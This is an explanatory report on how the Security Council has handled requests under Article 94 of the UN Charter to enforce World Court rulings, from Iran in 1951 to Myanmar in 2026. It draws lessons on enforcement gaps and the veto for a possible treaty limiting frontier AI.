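# Enforcing World Court Judgments Through the Security Council, and What the Record Implies for a Treaty on Frontier AI

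## The Charter rule on ignored World Court judgments

Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, if a state loses a case at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) and ignores the judgment, the winning state can take the matter to the UN Security Council, which can recommend or order steps to enforce the judgment. States have done this several times since 1951, but the Council has never adopted a measure under the article. This record matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments and UN officials are now discussing international agreements on the most capable AI systems. Such an agreement would need a way to respond to violations by states and also by private companies, which build nearly all of these systems.

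### The Court and its need for consent

The ICJ, often called the World Court, sits in The Hague and is the UN's principal judicial organ. All 193 UN members are automatically parties to its Statute, the treaty annexed to the Charter that sets out its powers. Only states can sue or be sued there, so a company cannot be a party to a case.

The Court can hear a dispute only if the states on both sides have consented, and being a party to the Statute does not count as consent. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) describes the forms that consent takes. Two states can agree to submit an existing dispute. A state can also make a general declaration, accepting in advance the Court's jurisdiction over any legal dispute with another state that has accepted the same. By September 2025, 74 states had done so, but neither the United States nor China has such a declaration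 in force. Hundreds of treaties also contain a jurisdiction clause, by which the parties agree in advance that disputes about the treaty may go to the Court. The Gambia relied on the clause in the Genocide Convention to sue Myanmar in 2019, as did Ukraine against Russia in 2022 and South Africa against Israel in 2023. If an AI treaty included the United States and China, a clause of this kind would be the realistic way to bring disputes about it to the Court, and the negotiators would have to write it in.

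The Security Council probably cannot give the Court jurisdiction over a state that does not consent. Under Article 36 of the Charter, it may recommend that states take a legal dispute to the Court. It has formally done this once, in 1947, after British warships struck mines in Albania's Corfu Channel. Britain argued that the recommendation by itself gave the Court jurisdiction. The Court found that Albania had accepted its jurisdiction in a letter, so it did not need to rule on Britain's argument, but seven judges wrote separately that the argument had not convinced them. The question has not come up again, according to *A Primer on the Relationship between the Security Council and the ICJ* (Wiheba, 2024).

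### The words of Article 94

Under the article's first paragraph, every UN member that takes part in a case "undertakes to comply with the decision" the Court reaches. This duty is unconditional. The second paragraph applies when a state does not do what a judgment requires of it. In that event "the other party" can turn to the Security Council, and the Council can recommend or order steps to enforce the judgment "if it deems necessary".

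"The other party" is the opposing state in the case, in practice the winner. Only that state has recourse to the Council under Article 94, although any UN member can bring a dangerous dispute to the Council's attention under Article 35. The Court has no part in the procedure, though it is often mistakenly said to refer disobedient states to the Council. The only referral the Charter provides for between the two bodies is from the Council to the Court, as in the Corfu Channel case. Wiheba considers it unclear whether the Council must wait for a request, since the words "if it deems necessary" could be read to let it act unprompted.

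Those same words give the Council almost complete discretion, including over whether to act at all. The paragraph contains no deadline, no duty to hold a vote and no procedure for establishing a breach, so the winning state alleges non-compliance and the Council's members decide for themselves whether it occurred. A final judgment gives the winning state a legal right against the loser, but the state can only ask the Council to act.

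If the Council does act, it can make either a recommendation or a decision. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so a decision could oblige them all to cut off trade with the losing state or freeze its assets. A recommendation obliges nobody and would leave the losing state as it was before, bound by a judgment it was already ignoring. A resolution's label does not settle which of the two it is. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the Court held that one must analyse a resolution's language carefully before concluding that it binds.

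States have used the article. Nicaragua asked for an emergency meeting in October 1986 over a judgment against the United States, and Honduras wrote to the Council in 2002 over one concerning El Salvador. But the Council has not used its own power under the article. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, made this point about the first seventy years in *In Hindsight* (2017), and Garay and colleagues repeated it in 2025. The states' requests matter for anyone designing a treaty, because without them one could suppose that the mechanism was sound and merely untried.

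### From the League to San Francisco

The ICJ replaced the Permanent Court of International Justice, which the Covenant of the League of Nations had provided for and which collapsed along with the League. Under Article 13 of the Covenant, members promised to carry out awards and decisions in good faith, and if one failed to, the League's Council had a duty to propose steps to give effect to the ruling. The Charter's drafters instead gave the Security Council the power to issue binding orders but did not require it to act.

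In April 1945 a committee of jurists from 44 states met in Washington and drafted the new Court's Statute, working from the old one. The San Francisco conference then settled the Charter. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen had argued in 1944 that the next step towards peace was a treaty setting up a court with compulsory jurisdiction over as many states as possible, but the delegates kept the requirement that states consent to the Court's jurisdiction. They also foresaw that a losing state might refuse to comply. Garay and colleagues, drawing on Constanze Schulte's 2004 study of compliance with the Court, report a fear that refusal would create "new political tensions" and call for "immediate political action". That fear explains why the drafters sent the problem to the Security Council, which they deliberately left free not to act.

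The great powers also insisted at San Francisco on a privileged position in the Council, and the voting rule reflects it. Of the Council's fifteen members, five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten are elected for two years. Under Article 27, a procedural decision needs nine votes. A substantive decision needs nine votes and no vote against from a permanent member, which gives each permanent member a veto. An abstention by a permanent member does not block a resolution, although the Charter refers to their "concurring votes". The Corfu Channel resolution of 1947, for example, passed with eight votes when the Council had eleven members, even though the Soviet Union abstained. A request for enforcement can therefore fail because one permanent member votes against it or because any seven members do not vote for it.

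A permanent member that had lost in The Hague could not veto enforcement against itself if enforcement fell under Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council acts under that chapter, as Britain did in 1947. No such duty applies under Chapter VII, on threats to the peace, which contains the powers to impose sanctions and authorise force. Wiheba notes that lawyers have never settled whether Article 94(2) belongs to Chapter VI, belongs to Chapter VII or is a separate power. In practice, the United States voted against the 1986 draft resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment Nicaragua had won, and the draft failed. This enforcement gap means that a ruling can be fully binding in law while no body is both able and willing to compel compliance.

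### Judgments, provisional measures and advisory opinions

The reach of Article 94 depends on what the Court has issued. The article's second paragraph expressly covers judgments, which are the Court's final rulings in disputes between states. A judgment binds only the states in the dispute, and only in respect of that case.

Provisional measures are orders that the Court makes while a case is pending, to protect the parties' rights until judgment. For decades it was uncertain whether states had to obey them. In 2001 the Court held that they are binding, in *LaGrand*, a case Germany had brought against the United States. It reasoned that a power to protect rights until the final judgment would make little sense if the parties could disregard the orders. It is still unsettled whether the Council can enforce them under Article 94. The article's first paragraph, on the duty to comply, uses the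 word "decision", which covers orders as well as judgments, but the second, on recourse to the Council, mentions only a "judgment". On a literal reading, a state that defies provisional measures breaks the Charter, but its opponent has no right of recourse under Article 94.

This matters in practice because such orders are no longer rare. Garay and colleagues count ten in the Court's first fifty years and eight in the twelve months to July 2024. They are also the rulings the Court issues while a war or an alleged atrocity is still going on. The Council can give them some support without relying on Article 94, as it did when it referred to the Court's orders in its resolutions on the American hostages in Tehran in 1979 and on Bosnia in 1993.

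An advisory opinion is the Court's answer to a legal question from a UN body. States cannot ask for one, there is no losing party, and the opinion is not binding, though it carries considerable legal authority. The Charter has no equivalent of Article 94(2) for advisory opinions. A treaty can make them binding, as the constitution of the International Labour Organization does for opinions that the organization requests. The Security Council has asked for an opinion only once, in 1970, on the consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, and it later called on states to act on the answer.

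### AI and the agreements that exist so far

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) uses "frontier AI" to mean the most advanced general-purpose systems, those at or beyond the level of today's best models. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, for example Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Its home state is the state whose law governs it and whose authorities can compel it. For all three companies, that is the United States.

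Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Proposals to regulate AI often use it to set thresholds, such as 10^26 operations. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips, all kept fully busy, would take less than twelve days.

As of December 2026, no international agreement sets a binding limit on the training compute or capabilities of frontier AI models. The closest thing to a binding text is a convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The organisation's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* calls it the world's first internationally binding legal text on AI, but it is binding only in form because it is not yet in force. The Dutch government's record of the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention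 on Artificial Intelligence* on Overheid.nl, lists twenty-one signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

It also has a different aim, to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it sets no limit on how powerful a model may be. It lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, so a company's obligations come from whichever government regulates it. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies. The EU has declared that it will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine that it will take "other appropriate measures".

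Companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 alongside governments, but it is a political declaration, not a treaty. The French presidency published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), names nine governments and nine companies. Developers commit to disclose the known risks of their models and to build mechanisms for shutting them down. They also commit to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much of the judgment to the developer. The French safety group CeSIA considers the text too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but neither China nor the United States did, and the United States is the only government with direct authority over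 all three companies.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more ambitious request. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that in Barbados on 23 November he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build these systems, which he compared with the makers of aircraft and medicines, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). No draft treaty accompanies his request, and it faces resistance.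 Bruun and colleagues note that in September 2025 the United States told the Council that centralised global governance of AI would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments.

Suppose that states agreed on a binding limit, in a treaty that gave the World Court jurisdiction over disputes, and that a frontier developer then broke the limit. Only states can be sued in the Court, so another state would have to sue the developer's home state for failing to restrain the company. If the home state lost and still did nothing, the winning state could turn to the Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. What happened to the states that have taken a judgment to the Council? When the Council did nothing for them, did anything else lead the other side to comply?

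## Four requests for enforcement, 1951 to 2002

Between 1951 and 2002, Britain, Nicaragua, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Honduras each asked the Security Council to enforce a ruling of the Court. None of the four obtained a measure under Article 94, and a veto blocked only one of the requests.

| Request | Ruling behind it | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Britain against Iran, September 1951 | Provisional measures of 5 July 1951 | Adjourned until the Court had ruled on its jurisdiction |
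| Nicaragua against the United States, October 1986 | Judgment of 27 June 1986 | Voted 11 to 1 for a call to comply, which the United States vetoed |
| Bosnia against Yugoslavia, April 1993 | Provisional measures of 8 April 1993 | Noted the order and acted under Chapter VII |
| Honduras against El Salvador, January 2002 | Judgment of 11 September 1992 | Took no enforcement step |

Only Nicaragua and Honduras had final judgments in their favour, as the text of Article 94(2) requires, while Britain and Bosnia had only provisional measures. Garay and colleagues count both kinds of ruling as "decisions" when they discuss compliance, and on that broader reading all four requests count as uses of Article 94(2).

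### Nicaragua's judgment against the United States

In 1979 the left-wing Sandinista movement overthrew Nicaragua's ruler, Anastasio Somoza. Former members of his National Guard and other opponents of the Sandinistas then formed an armed force, the contras, with American support and guidance, and attacked Nicaragua from bases in Honduras. In 1983 and 1984 US operatives also mined Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued the United States on 9 April 1984.

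In a 1946 declaration, the United States accepted the Court's jurisdiction and promised six months' notice before ending that acceptance. On 6 April 1984, three days before Nicaragua filed its case, Secretary of State George Shultz informed the UN that the declaration no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. The Court held that the notice period bound the United States, so the letter came too late to stop the case.

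Nicaragua's own acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction was more doubtful. It relied on its 1929 declaration to the old Permanent Court, but it had apparently never deposited the papers needed to make that declaration binding. The ICJ's Statute carries over old declarations that are "still in force". Eleven judges reasoned that Nicaragua's had no expiry date and so kept a potential effect that became real when Nicaragua ratified the UN Charter and, with it, the Statute. Five judges disagreed. *Nicaragua Shall Not Be the Patrimony of Imperialists*, a book chapter that defends international adjudication, concedes that the dissenters arguably had the more persuasive legal argument on this point.

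Four of those five dissenters, though unpersuaded by the general declarations, still found that the Court could hear the case under a jurisdiction clause in a 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation, which both governments had negotiated and ratified. Only the American judge, Stephen Schwebel, denied jurisdiction altogether.

In January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part in the case, and in October it gave notice that it would end its 1946 declaration entirely, effective April 1986. Withdrawal could not undo the Court's jurisdiction over a case already before it. The Statute allows the Court to proceed when a party is absent, provided the Court is satisfied that the other side's claim is well founded.

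On 27 June 1986, the International Court of Justice gave judgment in *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The American declaration had excluded disputes under multilateral treaties unless all the affected parties were before the Court. The judges first voted eleven to four to apply that exclusion, so they decided the case under customary international law and the 1956 treaty instead of the UN Charter. By twelve votes to three, they found that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by training, arming and financing the contras. They ordered it to stop and to pay compensation, and left the amount for later proceedings if the two governments could not agree.

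### Two vetoes in three months

Nicaragua first went to the Council in July 1986, and its president, Daniel Ortega, came to New York to speak. The letter requesting the meeting did not rely squarely on Article 94, and Britain's ambassador, Sir John Thomson, complained that it emphasised the dispute between the two countries more than the judgment. Five non-aligned members proposed a draft resolution, S/18250, that urgently called for full compliance. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1986) records the vote on 31 July as eleven in favour, the United States against, and Britain, France and Thailand abstaining. Denmark voted in favour but said that an urgent call for compliance might be premature a month after the judgment.

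By October that objection had lost its force. President Reagan had signed a law giving the contras $100 million, and Nicaragua had shot down an American transport plane and captured a member of its crew. Nicaragua's ambassador, Nora Astorga, asked for an emergency meeting "in accordance with the provisions of Article 94" in her *Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua* (S/18415). The letter is one sentence long and concerns only non-compliance with the judgment.

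In the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1986), Ghana's ambassador, Victor Gbeho, calls the request "unprecedented" but properly founded on Article 94(2). It was unprecedented if one counts only requests to enforce a judgment. Gbeho also reminds the Americans that in January 1980, after the Court had ruled for them over the hostages in Tehran, their delegate credited it with "the authority of the world's highest tribunal on international legal matters".

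Gbeho noted that the Council could recommend or take measures, but said that in the circumstances it should simply show respect for the Court and its judgment. Ghana and four other members accordingly sponsored a mild text. The UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (1986), numbered S/18428, has two operative paragraphs. In one the Council "urgently calls for full and immediate compliance" with the judgment, and in the other it asks the Secretary-General to keep it informed. The draft contains no sanctions, no deadline and no finding that the United States had broken its duty under Article 94, although the preamble mentions continued American financing of military activities against Nicaragua. Iran's delegate said that the other side had pressed for concessions when the text was negotiated because Nicaragua's adversary was a permanent member.

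The Council voted on 28 October and split as it had in July. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Eighteenth Meeting* (1986) lists Australia, Bulgaria, China, Congo, Denmark, Ghana, Madagascar, the Soviet Union, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and Venezuela in favour. The United States voted against, and Britain, France and Thailand abstained. Two American allies, Australia and Denmark, voted for the call to comply, and the draft received two more votes than it needed.

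The American ambassador, Vernon Walters, opposed the draft on legal and political grounds. He argued that no court can assert jurisdiction where no basis for it exists, and that the judgment was therefore without foundation. The draft's sponsors had anticipated this by citing Article 36(6) of the Statute, under which the Court settles any dispute about its jurisdiction. If a losing state could reopen that question in the Council, the Court's ruling on it would not be final. Walters's political objection was that the draft treated a regional war as a quarrel between two countries and ignored Nicaragua's conduct towards its neighbours.

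Britain accepted the legal position but abstained because, Thomson said, the draft took no account of "wider political factors". He did not challenge the draft on legal grounds, and he pointed out that Britain was the only permanent member to accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. France objected to the draft's references to the judgment, both on substance and on the Court's role.

Thailand's ambassador raised a difficulty with Article 94 itself. He argued that the Council had not accepted that the United States was in breach merely by agreeing to meet. Before it could recommend or decide anything under the article, the Council would have to determine that a party had failed to perform its obligations, a legal question that a political body is badly placed to answer. He suggested that this might be why no state had invoked the article before. The difficulty was slight here because the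 United States openly rejected the judgment and had just increased its funding for the contras, but it would be serious if the losing state claimed to be complying.

### Whether the United States had to abstain

Commentators soon objected that the United States had acted as judge in its own cause. The duty to abstain under Article 27(3) of the Charter may support this objection. If the United States had been obliged to abstain, the October draft would have passed by eleven votes to none.

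The argument is that the United States was a party to a dispute with Nicaragua, as the Court had found, and that the draft was in substance a recommendation for settling that dispute peacefully, since it threatened no force and imposed no sanctions. Such recommendations belong to Chapter VI, where the duty to abstain applies. On this view, the kind of measure proposed matters more than the article the applicant cites.

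The text of Article 27(3) makes it hard to argue that a party must abstain from a vote under Article 94(2). The duty to abstain applies "in decisions under Chapter VI, and under paragraph 3 of Article 52", while Article 94 is in Chapter XIV, which deals with the Court. The mention of Article 52(3) especially weakens the argument, because that paragraph, on settling local disputes through regional bodies, is in Chapter VIII. The drafters therefore did look outside Chapter VI for decisions in which a party should not vote, and they could have added Article 94(2) in the same line. Article 27 also refers to a party to a "dispute", whereas Article 94 refers to a party to a "case", whose legal dispute the Court has already decided.

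The conduct of the states present supports the same conclusion. No speaker in the four October meetings raised Article 27(3), and nobody challenged the Council president's announcement that the draft had failed because of a permanent member's negative vote. Gbeho, who had sponsored the draft, called the veto "legitimate" and said that Ghana respected the decision. The July vote had offered better grounds for a challenge, because Nicaragua's letter had then presented the matter as a dispute, the term used in Chapter VI. Yet after that vote Astorga told the Council that the United States had "merely exercised its right to veto".

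A state in Nicaragua's position might do better to bring its request expressly under Chapter VI and demand at the outset that its opponent abstain. It could hope for a recommendation at most, because binding sanctions would very probably require Chapter VII, where its opponent could veto them.

### The General Assembly and the abandoned claim

Nicaragua next turned to the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote and none has a veto. On 3 November 1986 the Assembly adopted resolution 41/31 by 94 votes to 3 (El Salvador, Israel and the United States), with 47 abstentions. The resolution made the same urgent call for full and immediate compliance that the United States had vetoed six days earlier. Article 94 does not mention the Assembly, but Bonafé (2021) notes that its Charter powers are very broad and arguably extend to compliance with the Court's decisions. Those powers are to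 discuss and recommend. The Assembly repeated its call in each of the next three years, and the United States did not change its position on the judgment.

American policy did change, but for other reasons. Congress ended military aid to the contras in 1988, after the Iran-Contra scandal exposed secret funding for them and while Central American governments were negotiating their own peace settlement. In February 1990 the Sandinistas lost an election to Violeta Chamorro, whom Washington supported. The United States lifted its trade embargo, and the contras disbanded that summer.

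The compensation claim was still open. Nicaragua had asked the Court in 1987 to fix the amount and filed its written case in 1988, but the United States did not take part. The new government depended heavily on American aid and wanted good relations. In September 1991 it told the Court that it was giving up all further rights of action in the case, and referred to agreements with the United States on Nicaragua's economic development. The Court removed the case from its list on 26 September without having fixed a sum.

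Nicaragua's lawsuit still had some value despite the veto. *Nicaragua Shall Not Be the Patrimony of Imperialists* calls the veto an abuse of power but argues that it left intact the judgment's legal status and its value as an authoritative condemnation. A poor state can also bargain with a compensation claim that a court has upheld, although the terms on which Nicaragua gave up its claim reflected how much it needed American help. The Council's procedure contributed two public votes in which eleven of fifteen members supported compliance.

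### Britain's request over Iranian oil, 1951

Britain, a permanent member of the Security Council, made the first request in 1951, thirty-five years before Nicaragua's. It acted on behalf of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, the forerunner of BP, which held a 1933 concession to extract oil in southern Iran. The British government owned a majority of the company's shares. Iran nationalised its oil industry that spring, and on 26 May Britain sued in The Hague and asked the Court to protect the company's position until judgment.

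On 5 July the Court ordered, by ten votes to two, that the company should go on operating under its existing management, supervised by a board with two members from each government and a fifth from another country. The Court had not yet decided whether it had jurisdiction over the case, but it considered it enough that the claim did not fall completely outside its jurisdiction. Iran denied that the Court had jurisdiction, rejected the order and withdrew its general declaration within days. In late September it told the remaining British staff at the Abadan refinery to leave.

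Britain wrote to the Council on 28 September (S/2357) to complain that Iran had not complied with the provisional measures. Its first draft resolution called on Iran to comply with them and let the staff stay. The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia opposed discussing the complaint, but the other nine members voted to put it on the agenda.

Britain's ambassador, Sir Gladwyn Jebb, had to explain how Article 94(2) could apply when there was no judgment. He argued that a final judgment would be pointless if one party could defeat it in advance, so the power to enforce judgments had to cover the orders that protect them. The Court's own reasoning in *LaGrand*, fifty years later, was close to this. Jebb also relied on Article 41 of the Statute, which requires the Court to notify the Council of any provisional measures it indicates. He took this to imply that the Council could act on them. This second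 argument is weaker, because notice is useful to a body that watches for threats to peace even if it cannot enforce the order.

Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, came to New York to respond in person. He argued that nationalisation was Iran's domestic affair, that the Court had no jurisdiction and that the Council therefore had none. Several members were uneasy about enforcing an order from a court that might lack jurisdiction. Britain revised its draft twice, until it asked mainly for negotiations to resume. The draft still had little prospect of winning the seven votes then required, and the Soviet Union was likely to veto it anyway. On 19 October France proposed that the Council adjourn the debate until the Court had ruled on its jurisdiction. Eight members voted in favour, the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and Yugoslavia abstained.

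The Court ruled on 22 July 1952, by nine votes to five, that it lacked jurisdiction. Iran's declaration covered only disputes about treaties that Iran concluded afterward. Britain had argued that the 1933 concession was such a treaty because the League of Nations had helped bring it about. The Court held that the concession was a contract between a government and a foreign company, and that Britain was not a party to it. Even the British judge, Sir Arnold McNair, voted with the majority. The provisional measures lapsed, and the Council never returned to the complaint.

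The adjournment therefore spared the Council the embarrassment of pressing Iran to obey a court that had no jurisdiction over the case. But the delay also defeated the purpose of the measures, because the British staff had left Abadan before the Council finished its debate. Britain got part of what it wanted by other means. It organised a boycott of Iranian oil, and in August 1953 British and American intelligence services helped to overthrow Mosaddegh. The next year Iran's new government handed production to an international consortium in which the company held 40 per cent.

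### Bosnia's request, 1993

Bosnia also had only an order for provisional measures, but when it asked the Council to enforce the order, the Council was already using its strongest powers in the war. Bosnia had declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1992. Bosnian Serb forces, supported by the remaining Yugoslav state of Serbia and Montenegro, then seized much of the country and drove out or killed many of its Muslim inhabitants. On 20 March 1993 Bosnia sued that state under the jurisdiction clause of the Genocide Convention.

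On 8 April the Court ordered Yugoslavia to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide, and in particular to ensure that forces it directed or supported did not commit it. Bosnia had asked for more, including a statement of its right to obtain weapons, which would have conflicted with a UN arms embargo. The Court declined to go beyond rights under the Genocide Convention.

Within days Bosnian Serb forces were closing in on Srebrenica, an eastern town crowded with Muslim refugees. On 16 April Bosnia wrote to the Council, citing Article 94(2), and asked it to use Chapter VII to stop the assault and enforce the order. The Council unanimously adopted resolution 819 the same day. It took note of the Court's order in the preamble. In the operative part, it acted under Chapter VII to demand that all parties treat Srebrenica as a safe area free from armed attack, and that Yugoslavia stop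 supplying arms to the Bosnian Serb forces.

The Council acted within hours of Bosnia's request, but the resolution does not support counting this as the one success of Article 94(2). It does not cite Article 94 or find Yugoslavia in breach of the order. The Council acted under Chapter VII, which it had been using in the conflict since 1991, and it could have made the same demands if Bosnia had never gone to the Court. On 17 April it also adopted resolution 820, by thirteen votes to none with China and Russia abstaining, which threatened Yugoslavia with much tighter sanctions. The Council tied those sanctions to a peace plan that the Bosnian Serbs had refused to sign, so Yugoslavia could have avoided them without showing that it had obeyed the Court.

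No veto blocked Bosnia, and the Council's decisions were binding, but Bosnia lacked enough armed protection on the ground. The Court reaffirmed its order on 13 September 1993 and said the parties should implement it immediately and effectively. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces took Srebrenica from a small contingent of UN peacekeepers and murdered more than 7,000 men and boys. In its final judgment in 2007, the Court held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent that genocide and had disobeyed the provisional measures, but it awarded Bosnia no money for either breach.

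### Honduras's complaint against El Salvador, 2002

In the Council's debate of October 1986, Honduras's delegate accused Nicaragua's Sandinista government of using the Court and the Council for propaganda, at the expense of regional peace talks. In 2002 Honduras made its own request under Article 94(2), on legal grounds at least as firm as Nicaragua's.

Honduras and El Salvador fought a brief war in 1969 and had disputed parts of their border for much longer. In 1986 they jointly submitted the dispute to a five-judge chamber of the Court, so neither could later deny having consented. On 11 September 1992 the chamber divided six disputed stretches of land, most of which went to Honduras, and ruled on the islands and waters of the Gulf of Fonseca. Both governments said they accepted the judgment. Marking the new border on the ground and settling the status of people who were now in the other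 country then took years.

In January 2002 Honduras wrote to the Council that El Salvador was not carrying out the judgment, and asked it to intervene to secure compliance. El Salvador denied the charge. In a case like this, the Thai ambassador's difficulty of 1986 becomes real. El Salvador had not rejected the judgment, so to find it in breach the Council would have had to examine the progress of a border survey and decide who was responsible for the delay. The Council adopted no resolution on the request.

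The Council was free to ignore the letter, and it had little reason to act on a slow demarcation between two states at peace. The veto does not explain the outcome, because no permanent member was a party to the case. There was also no doubt about the kind of ruling or the Court's jurisdiction.

El Salvador instead went back to the Court on 10 September 2002, one day before the ten-year time limit expired, and applied for a revision of the judgment on one stretch of the border. It argued that new evidence showed the Goascorán river had once changed course. The chamber rejected the application in December 2003, by four votes to one. The two governments then finished the land boundary with the help of a survey by the Organization of American States, and reached a final settlement in 2006. Honduras got the border it had won fourteen years earlier without any action by the Security Council.

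## Myanmar's genocide judgment before the Council, 2026

On 19 November 2026 the Court found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine. Eighteen days later the Security Council debated the judgment in public but made no decision. Myanmar does not have the veto that the United States used in 1986, but China and Russia do, and both defended Myanmar.

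### The Gambia's lawsuit

In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police and army posts, Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations in northern Rakhine. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia, a small West African state, sued Myanmar on 11 November 2019, according to Legal Action Worldwide's *Frequently Asked Questions Rohingya Genocide International Court of Justice Merits Hearings*. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of Muslim countries, supported the suit.

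The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention's jurisdiction clause. The United States and China opted out of that clause when they joined the convention, so no state could have used it to sue either country without that country's consent. They could also opt out of a similar clause in an AI treaty unless the treaty prohibited it.

In January 2020, ten weeks after the application, the Court unanimously ordered provisional measures. Myanmar had to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya, preserve evidence and report regularly to the Court, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). The Council discussed the order in a closed meeting that February but could not agree even on a statement, because China and Vietnam objected.

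The army seized power in February 2021 and took over Myanmar's defence, including an objection that The Gambia could not sue over crimes that had not injured it. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), the Court rejected this objection by fifteen votes to one, because every party to the Genocide Convention has a legal interest in the others' compliance. The Gambia could therefore bring the case despite having no border with Myanmar, but it is also the only state that can turn to the Security Council under Article 94(2) if Myanmar does not comply. Bangladesh hosts about 1.2 million Rohingya refugees, by the UN refugee agency's estimate, but has no such right because it was not a party to the case.

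### The judgment of 19 November

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the Court examined events in Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu in detail, then attacks elsewhere, and looked for what they had in common. According to an unofficial guide, *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the judges accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead and found that the destruction had affected about 392 villages.

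| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| Myanmar committed genocide | 9 to 6 |
| It failed to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks | 9 to 6 |
| It failed to punish those responsible | 11 to 4 |
| It failed to pass the laws the convention requires | 14 to 1 |
| It did not directly and publicly incite private persons to commit genocide | 14 to 1 |

The judges disagreed mainly about intent. Genocide requires intent to destroy a group in whole or in part, which the Court had to infer from Myanmar's conduct. It considered discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and the way troops singled out Rohingya villages, and said it was "fully convinced". The six dissenters had no doubt that the army had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought its conduct could also reasonably be explained by a wish to drive the Rohingya out or punish them collectively.

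The Court had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide, as AFP reported in *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). In 2007 it found only that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide.

Myanmar must end any continuing violations, investigate suspects and, where the evidence warrants it, prosecute them. It must also change its law, let displaced Rohingya return safely, and give back or replace their property, with compensation where that is not enough. It must report to the Court within two years on what it has restored and what compensation it is offering. The Court will settle the amount of compensation later. Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains that the judgment is final and cannot be appealed.

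Some of these orders are easier to enforce than others. If the army keeps attacking Rohingya civilians, other states can already see a breach. A failure to return property or pay compensation will be hard to prove before November 2028, because until then the government can say that it is still preparing its report. The government may also argue that it is unable to comply. By the end of 2024 the Arakan Army, an ethnic rebel force, had driven the government's troops out of northern Rakhine, where most refugees would return.

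### Myanmar's rejection and the calls for a meeting

Myanmar's government denied genocide and called the ruling a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). It also stepped up its military campaign. The UN received reports that some 114 airstrikes killed 80 people across the country between 20 and 28 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council Live* (2026).

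On the day of the judgment, Britain expelled Myanmar's military attaché, summoned the embassy's chargé d'affaires and called for an urgent Council meeting, the Burmese broadcaster DVB reported on 20 November 2026. Two days later France said it would seek a meeting too. Its foreign ministry noted that the Council may be asked to take measures when a party fails to comply with a ruling, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France seeks UN Security Council meeting over Myanmar rejection of ICJ ruling*. Both countries had abstained in 1986, when the Court had ruled against their ally, the United States.

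France was describing Article 94(2), but only a party to the case can invoke it. France and Britain were among the eleven states that intervened to argue about how the Court should interpret the Genocide Convention, and that kind of intervention does not make a state a party. As Council members, they could still ask for a meeting without Article 94. Britain is also the Council's "penholder" on Myanmar, the member that by custom drafts its texts on the country. Two months before the ruling, the Special Advisory Council's *Navigating the Forthcoming ICJ Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), a plan for supportive states, addressed its recommendations on the Council to Britain in that role.

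### The briefing of 7 December

The Council's first open briefing on Myanmar since April 2024 began with the UN special envoy, Julie Bishop, who asked whether states had "the moral courage to match legal accountability with sustained political action", according to AsiaOne's *UN rights council calls on Myanmar to comply with UN court* (2026). Theresa Lazaro, envoy of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), offered less. ASEAN's leaders had finished their summit before the judgment, and its members had not agreed on a statement since, Radio Free Asia's Burmese service (2026) reports.

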